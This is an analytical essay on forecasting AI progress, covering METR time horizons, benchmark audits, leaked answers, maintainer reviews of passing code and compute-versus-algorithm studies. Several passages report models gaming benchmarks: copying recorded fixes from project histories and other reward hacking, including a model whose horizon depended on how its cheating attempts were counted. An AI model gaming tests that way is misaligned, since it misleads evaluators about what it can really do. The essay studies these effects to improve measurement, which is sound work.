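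In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord took a METR chart of models' time horizons against spending and divided the cost by the length of the task in human hours. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, as much as a human software engineer, for two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, possibly several times too high.

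Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) objects that larger tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. Suppose an agent spends $4 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $32 on an eight-hour task. The cost has risen eightfold, but if a person costs $120 an hour, both agents cost about 3% as much as human work. Such progress can continue without making AI more expensive relative to people, but progress that requires a growing share of the human cost would eventually make AI uneconomical.

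Ord's method also tends to overstate hourly costs. The chart shows the most an agent could spend on a task, not what it typically spent. A model's two-hour horizon depends partly on its successes at longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough for those too. In a discussion of the Redwood essay, Ryan Greenblatt added that METR had produced the curves by cutting off runs early, so they probably don't show the best performance available at each price.

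There is little evidence in METR's published run data that costs have grown faster than task length. For successful runs near a model's 50% horizon, the tokens cost roughly 3% as much as human work, and this share hasn't risen from one leading model to the next. The horizon's doubling time since 2024 stays at about three months when spending is capped at anywhere from a quarter to a thirty-second of the human cost. These figures use approximate token prices. Models may also succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which could make the 3% too low, but this would hide a rising trend only if the effect had grown stronger with newer models.

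## Audits of benchmarks and comparisons with real work

A fault in a benchmark can change a score without any change in the models, their scaffolds or their budgets. Suppose a share f of the tasks is faulty, so that the grader rejects correct solutions. Let q be a model's success rate on the sound tasks, and c its success rate on the faulty ones, which it can pass only by luck or by knowing what the grader expects. Then

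score = (1 − f)q + fc

If c is zero, the score can't exceed 1 − f. The curve flattens as it nears that ceiling, and a forecaster may mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress. Leaked answers raise c, so the curve can climb past the ceiling. Leaked answers and reward hacking both raise q, so either can make the curve rise when the models are no better at the work. A new version of the test usually changes both f and the difficulty of the tasks, so scores from before and after the change are not on the same scale.

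### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark 18 months after releasing it.

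The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the described task. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs.

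The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, so the highest score a model could reach honestly is about 84%. This figure is rough because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might pass some of them by guessing. The audit also left out the other 362 tasks, although o3 had solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the highest honest score at 90% to 95%.

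Near a benchmark's ceiling, a small gain in score can reflect a large improvement. If the models failed all 82 faulty tasks, a model scoring 74.9% overall passed 90% of the sound tasks, and one scoring 80.9% passed 97%. The failure rate on sound tasks would then have fallen by more than two-thirds while the highest published score rose by six points.

### Leaked answers

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, so the model evidently had information about later releases.

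Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record rose in six months. Leaked answers didn't necessarily cause the rise, because the previous record-holder may have solved some of the same problems. But a six-point rise could come from rapid improvement under a low ceiling or from slow improvement helped by leaked answers, and these have opposite implications for a forecast.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks, along with the results of audits and leak checks, and the unstated requirements in their tests.

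OpenAI also tested for leaks directly by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. This is convincing evidence that some of the material was in the models' training data. It is much weaker evidence of how far their scores rose as a result, because OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorized.

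By May 2026, Claude Mythos had reached 93.9%, according to the online guide theorydelta. That is ten points above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have memorized some answers and guessed others from these projects' naming conventions. Either way, scores at the top of the curve partly measure how well models meet unstated requirements.

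The faulty tasks can't account for the benchmark's earlier rise from 40% to over 80%, because they make up only 16 points. Leaked answers to sound tasks could have contributed more than that. The best evidence against a large effect from leaks comes from another suite, where METR found that leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by no more than 10%.

### The replacement benchmark

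When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer leaks and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on the public version of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of every task, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. The two results are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were so loose that an incomplete fix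 could pass. Loose tests raise scores, while unsolvable tasks limit how high scores can go.

A model scored 80.3% on the benchmark by passing 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Loose tests can't explain all of those passes, because the engineers named loose tests as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. At least about 36 of the passes were therefore on tasks with a different main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description.

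Still, the broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise. If the best model had gone from failing all of them to passing all of them, that would account for only 34 of the 57 points. The success rate on sound tasks must have at least doubled, from at most 35% to at least 70%. Some of those passing solutions may have been copied, though. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

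Private code makes this kind of copying much harder. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight pairings of model and scaffold on code licensed from real businesses. The best pairing, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, passed 38.8% of its runs. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so even with 80 runs per pairing, the standard error is about 13 points if the tasks vary as much as those near GPT-5's horizon in the earlier example. The low score may also be due to harder tasks, so it can't show how much leaked answers had raised scores on other benchmarks.

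### Reward hacking and rescoring

Copying a recorded solution is a form of reward hacking. To prevent this on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all project history after the original bug report and blocks internet access. It also instructs models in the prompt not to change the tests.

Rates of reward hacking differ greatly between tests. In the flight-delay experiment described earlier, only 3% of runs broke the rules. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that over half of the apparent successes on SWE-Bench Pro may be retrieved answers, but this second-hand figure comes from a company blog and deserves little weight. Kwa and colleagues found that reward hacking had no meaningful effect on METR's first trend, but the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

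An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. A model attempts four-hour tasks 100 times. It passes honestly in 40 runs, fails in 40 and cheats in 20. The horizons below use METR's formula with natural logarithms and β = 0.6, roughly the slope of Claude Opus 4.6's curve. At a 60% success rate, for example, the odds of success are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the horizon is 4 × 1.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 7.9 hours.

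| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 60% | about 8 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 4 hours |
| Count as failures | 40% | about 2 hours |

The choice of how to count runs in which the model cheated changes the horizon fourfold, which is two doublings, or almost nine months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. No rule is clearly right. Counting these runs as passes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on them as on the others, but models may cheat more often when they are stuck.

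If models cheat at a constant rate, the choice to count cheating runs as passes or failures mostly moves the whole curve up or down. If newer models cheat more, counting those runs as passes makes the trend too steep, and counting them as failures can make it too shallow. A forecaster therefore needs scores calculated both ways for old and new models.

### Changes of version

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified tests, and scores rose significantly. A chart that joined the old and new results would show a jump that no new model had caused. Epoch AI reran key models and now starts its default chart at the new version.

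Developers' published scores on the same benchmark don't always cover the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, while Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later models on all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its system. Leaving them out could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, but the likely effect is far smaller, because models had solved at least 11 of the 16 elsewhere.

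A new version of a benchmark distorts a trend more if it affects strong and weak models differently. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the time horizons of seven models on METR's old and new task suites. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the new horizons to the old has a slope of 1.206, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

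This stretching almost reproduces the change in METR's trend. The old suite gave doubling times of 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Dividing these by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the new suite's 131 and 89 days. This supports METR's view that the difference came mainly from the change of tasks. The new suite may still be more accurate, since it has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones.

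Seven models are too few to measure the stretching precisely. Costa's 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect could range from negligible to twice the estimate. Detecting a 10% stretch reliably would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

### What the public record leaves out

Costa set out to forecast AI progress from training compute, the computing power used to train a model, but found too little public data to do so. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and only seven have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon.

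Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the sample's 27 closed models, including all those from 2026. The 35 open-weight models all have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon. The gaps therefore depend on companies' disclosure policies, and filling them in as if they were random would bias a forecast.

The measurements also come from few sources, with METR supplying 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources. All 52 results share METR's tasks, human timings and methods, so an error in any of these would affect all of them. Costa chose the 62 systems partly for the planned forecast and doesn't claim that they represent the whole field, so METR's share of all published measurements is probably much smaller. However, forecasts that use time horizons do depend on METR.

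Academic papers could supply more independent evidence, but most test models that are already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 eligible studies of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best public model at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale.

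The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. A trend drawn from these papers would therefore understate both the capability of frontier models and how fast it is improving.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the full-text papers give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that give a date and cover a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. It may be smaller in these papers because researchers who report dates choose better models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late.

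The papers also often omit the setup. Only 21% of full-text articles on reasoning models mention whether reasoning was switched on. A forecaster reading the others can't tell whether a low score is due to the model's limits or to reasoning being switched off. Yet about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

### Code that passes tests but not review

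Even a sound test may measure something narrower than the work it represents. A programmer's change has to satisfy the people who maintain the software, but a benchmark only requires it to pass certain tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures this difference on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

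Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

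METR's more relevant finding for trends is that acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This evidence is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than benchmark scores.

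The acceptance rate can also rise by fewer percentage points than the benchmark score while growing just as fast in relative terms. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing changes, a rise in the benchmark score from 40% to 80% would raise the acceptance rate from 20% to 40%. The benchmark score would gain twice as many points, but both figures would double. METR's results therefore give good reason to discount the level of the benchmark score, but much less reason to discount its trend.

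The difference also doesn't show the limit of what the models can do. Each agent submitted its change once, without the feedback that a human programmer would normally get. METR expects that the same models could fix many of the problems in the rejected changes with better prompting and elicitation.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Company data are closer to the work that many forecasts are about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. It estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates for two ranges of task length.

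| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Three days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that such data contradict extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam compared horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with horizons inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The first comparison is fairer, because the second also includes any lead that other companies' models have.

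Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure is Naam's reading of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to October 13. The OpenAI figure is easier to check. Treating the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and fitting METR's formula gives these results:

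| Fitted from OpenAI's figures | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |

Sixteen minutes is close enough to Naam's 12 minutes to support the claim of a very large gap. The gap is smaller but still large at a 50% success rate, where 2 hours 13 minutes is about one-eighteenth of the working week that The Information reported for recent models on METR's tasks.

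The usual reply is that the two sets of tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge about the project. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second kind as core software engineering. The same agents would average 52% on an even mix of the two kinds and 39% if a quarter of the tasks were monitoring.

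The two sets may also measure time differently. METR timed people who were new to the code, and in its comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a task it puts at 12 minutes could take METR's testers 1 to 3.6 hours. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. The comparison covered only a few problems, but no other single difference seems able to explain as much of the gap.

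Naam also lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. A real request may be impossible because of a missing file or a mistaken assumption, and such requests lower an 80% horizon just as faulty tasks cap benchmark scores. If 15% of the October tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16, and if a quarter were impossible, it would be just under an hour. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a meaningful part of the gap, but they could not account for a factor of 30 on their own.

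OpenAI also counts a task as unsuccessful if a person had to step in. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. If this was still true in October, agents finished 35% of such tasks alone, and more than 70% if tasks completed with human help are included. However, the earlier report's success rates left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would make the rates too high if many of those tasks had failed.

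A forecast depends more on the difference in growth rates than on the size of the gap. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which delays a forecast by about 22 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The fit above supports this for the 80% horizon, but for the 50% horizon it gives a doubling time of five months, not far from METR's.

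The 50% result is more trustworthy, because the 80% horizon requires extending a curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The original percentages, which don't depend on a curve, also show rapid growth. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. A horizon of 16 minutes would take about two years to grow to a full working day at the faster rate and nearly eight at the slower one.

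The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the tasks as ones researchers had delegated, and people tend to delegate harder work as they come to trust an agent. If OpenAI's researchers did this, the agents improved faster than the company's figures suggest. If they instead learned which requests agents handle well, part of the rise came from better delegation. Giving old and new agents the same sample of past requests would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what researchers delegated.

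## Studies that pool many benchmarks or relate scores to computing power

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound and no answers have leaked, its scores can rise steeply while models improve at a steady pace, because of how it counts success. Suppose a task has 32 steps, like AISI's range The Last Ones, and only a complete run counts. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^32.

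| Success per step | Average steps before first failure | Whole task completed | Length with a 50% chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% | 69 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 98% adds 33 percentage points to the completion rate. The last column gives the task length n at which the completion rate is 50%. Solving p^n = 0.5, where p is the per-step accuracy, gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. This length roughly doubles whenever the per-step error rate halves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to show that the length of tasks a model can complete may grow exponentially even as gains in per-step accuracy shrink.

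Now suppose the error rate starts at 10% and halves every six months. The completion rate on the 32-step task rises from 3% to 19%, 44%, 67% and then 82%. A forecaster with only the first three scores would think progress was speeding up, and one with only the last three would think it was slowing down, even though the error rate fell at the same pace throughout.

The steps in real tasks aren't independent or equally hard. The same paper found that models' step accuracy changes over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes. The arithmetic therefore shows how a jump can arise, but it isn't a formula for extrapolating real scores. The jump is still real to a user who needs the whole task done, but it doesn't show that something sudden happened inside the model.

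### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They wrote that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric had produced many of the jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". In one example, the GPT-3 family's accuracy seemed to jump on problems with long answers. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right, so the table above applies. The same models improved smoothly when scored with a metric that gives partial credit.

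*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of the argument. Suppose a model's underlying score grows smoothly with its scale s, for example as a log s + b, with some variation around that value. If a benchmark reports only how often the score exceeds a threshold τ, the reported number can stay near zero over a wide range of scales and then rise sharply.

Later experiments found jumps that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at intermediate points in their training. It measured accuracy, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, and the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only after the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

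Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition that differed only in their random starting point. The models' scores fell into separate clusters even under a continuous metric. If a developer trains one model of each size, a jump between two sizes may partly reflect which model happened to learn the skill.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also questions their test for emergence, which requires the full range of scores to be 100 times the median difference. An October 2026 account, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

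Forecasters can check whether partial credit or step accuracy was rising before the headline score jumped. If so, they could have predicted the jump, and they should extrapolate the smoother measure. If every measure jumped together, trends from earlier models are unreliable for forecasting.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Another check is whether other benchmarks rose at the same time. This is harder than it sounds, because developers and testers rarely run all models on the same tests, and a benchmark that was useful in 2023 may be saturated by 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale with this equation:

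score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b is high if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so that scores rise steeply once models' capability gets close to D_b.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the first GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. With three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3, the same difference in capability produces very different rises:

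| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy) | 99.2% | nearly 100% | less than 1 point |
| 2 (medium) | 23% | 88% | 64 points |
| 4 (hard) | 0.1% | 1.7% | less than 2 points |

The steepness of a rise on one benchmark therefore depends as much on where its tasks fall in difficulty as on how much models have improved. The equation separates these two effects by using benchmarks of different difficulty that have some models in common.

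Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Although the calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, the estimated capability of leading models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

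They gave the units some meaning by relating them to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all, even though METR's tasks are mostly software, but few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a time horizon.

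At this conversion rate, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, which means it doubles about every four months. This agrees with METR's recent trend but does little to confirm it, because the conversion rate comes from METR's horizons. The result does show that METR's suite and a much broader set of benchmarks rank models in a similar order, with similar gaps between them. The recent rise in horizons is therefore unlikely to be specific to METR's tasks.

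Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the growth rate. In the best fit, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, a 1.95-fold increase. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration was as likely as not to begin with, and the method always detected real ones, a detection would still leave a 28% chance that growth had not accelerated.

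The scale has other weaknesses. Many scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The weighting is also arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in autumn 2026

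Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the index and GPT-5 has 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

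The acceleration itself is more certain than its date. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth had risen from about 8 to about 15 points a year, with a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. It dated the break in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Fitted break dates are imprecise, so reasoning models may still have caused the acceleration, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

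Epoch AI's September trend line gives 168 points for November 12, 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 gave its score as 174. That is six points above the trend line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

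This result is notable, but it is at the edge of the interval rather than far outside it. Revisions to the scale had also raised some models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in the data that Epoch AI used for the trend and 162 two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in mid-September, almost exactly on the line, and 169 by November. If similar revisions raised the scores of all the best models by three points, half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend would disappear. Refitting the line to the revised scores would show whether it does.

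A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. In September, according to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so a forecaster interested in programming would have picked the wrong leader from the overall index.

### Errors that pooling can't average out

Averaging over many benchmarks reduces errors that affect one benchmark at a time, such as a few broken graders, but not errors that the benchmarks share. By the earlier formula for related problems, averaging 38 benchmarks whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would reduce error only about as much as averaging three independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

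Elicitation is a particular problem because it can improve on every benchmark at once. Let e_m be the gain that model m gets from its scaffold, prompts and token budget. The equation then becomes

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m + e_m − D_b))

Only the sum C_m + e_m affects the scores, so no amount of benchmark data can separate the two. If elicitation helps on some benchmarks but not others, the difference will appear as a poor fit. If it helps on all of them, the index simply rises. The remedy, as with a single benchmark, is to rerun older models with the new set-up.

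Developers' training choices can also raise many scores together. The strongest evidence for this comes from an April 2026 report by Epoch AI, which found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work, so the faster progress on the other three measures may partly reflect what developers have been training for.

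WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from acceleration on many benchmarks that everything accelerated. A better test would use tasks that developers have little reason to train on and include enough old models to establish the earlier trend.

### Predicting scores from compute or a common factor

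If a common ability underlies most benchmark scores, a forecaster should be able to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few underlying abilities accounted for the results of about 100 public models. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into these abilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves, and scores on simpler tests predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent.

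Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, measured how well such predictions work on later models. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next one. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either the common factor (a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of their variation as possible) or Elo (a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer).

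The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for leading models, in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 points is small enough to distinguish a benchmark that models are starting to solve from one they have nearly solved, but too large to detect a modest change in the pace of progress. The error estimates are rough because each test group contained few leading models. All six test benchmarks consisted of questions or instructions rather than agent tasks, so errors on agent tasks could be larger.

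Release date worked well here as a predictor for leading models because it tracks both growing compute and improving algorithms. If either changes pace, forecasts based on release date will still follow the old trend. Across all 38 models, which include small and large models released around the same time, release date was the worst of the four predictors, with an error of 14.6 points.

Elicitation mattered more than the choice of forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold. This 29-point difference is more than three times the typical error of their best method. They therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation and warned that the high-elicitation points almost always came from different scaffolds.

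### More compute or better algorithms

Whether a forecast can assume that past growth will continue depends on what drove that growth. Training compute requires money and electricity, so a trend that depends on it could slow if spending slows. The effects of compute and algorithms are difficult to separate because both have improved together.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and its developer:

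ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log c + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the score, c is the training compute, δ_t is the algorithmic progress that all developers share, ν_j is the developer's own advantage, and ε is whatever is specific to the model. Ten times as much compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, which would take a score from 50% to 69%. Shared algorithmic progress over the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

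An estimated 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier is due to compute, because the compute of the best models in the data grew nearly 5,000-fold. Algorithms mattered much more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so one unusual release can look like a change in the field's progress.

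The 80% to 90% figure is probably too high for the real frontier. The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the data for the earliest period, but GPT-4 came out in the same period. On the ECI, GPT-4 scores 126 and Llama 2 70B scores 114. Starting from GPT-4 would leave a smaller increase in compute to explain later gains.

Ho and colleagues took a different approach. To measure the effect of compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each with its own fixed training recipe. They modelled capability as

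C_m = k log F_m + b

where F_m is training compute, k is the gain from more of it and b is the quality of the algorithms. With the average k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. Algorithms alone would then add about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total of 0.55.

Uncertainty could explain most of what looks like a serious disagreement with Mertens and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on the Llama family and the statistical error. Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain works out to three- to fourfold a year, well inside that range. Much of the remaining difference comes from how much compute growth each study had to account for.

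Neither study provides much evidence about progress in 2026. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and their compute figures count only model size and the amount of training text, not the computing power a model uses while it answers. Some of the gains these methods attribute to better algorithms may therefore come from increases in computing power that they don't count.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

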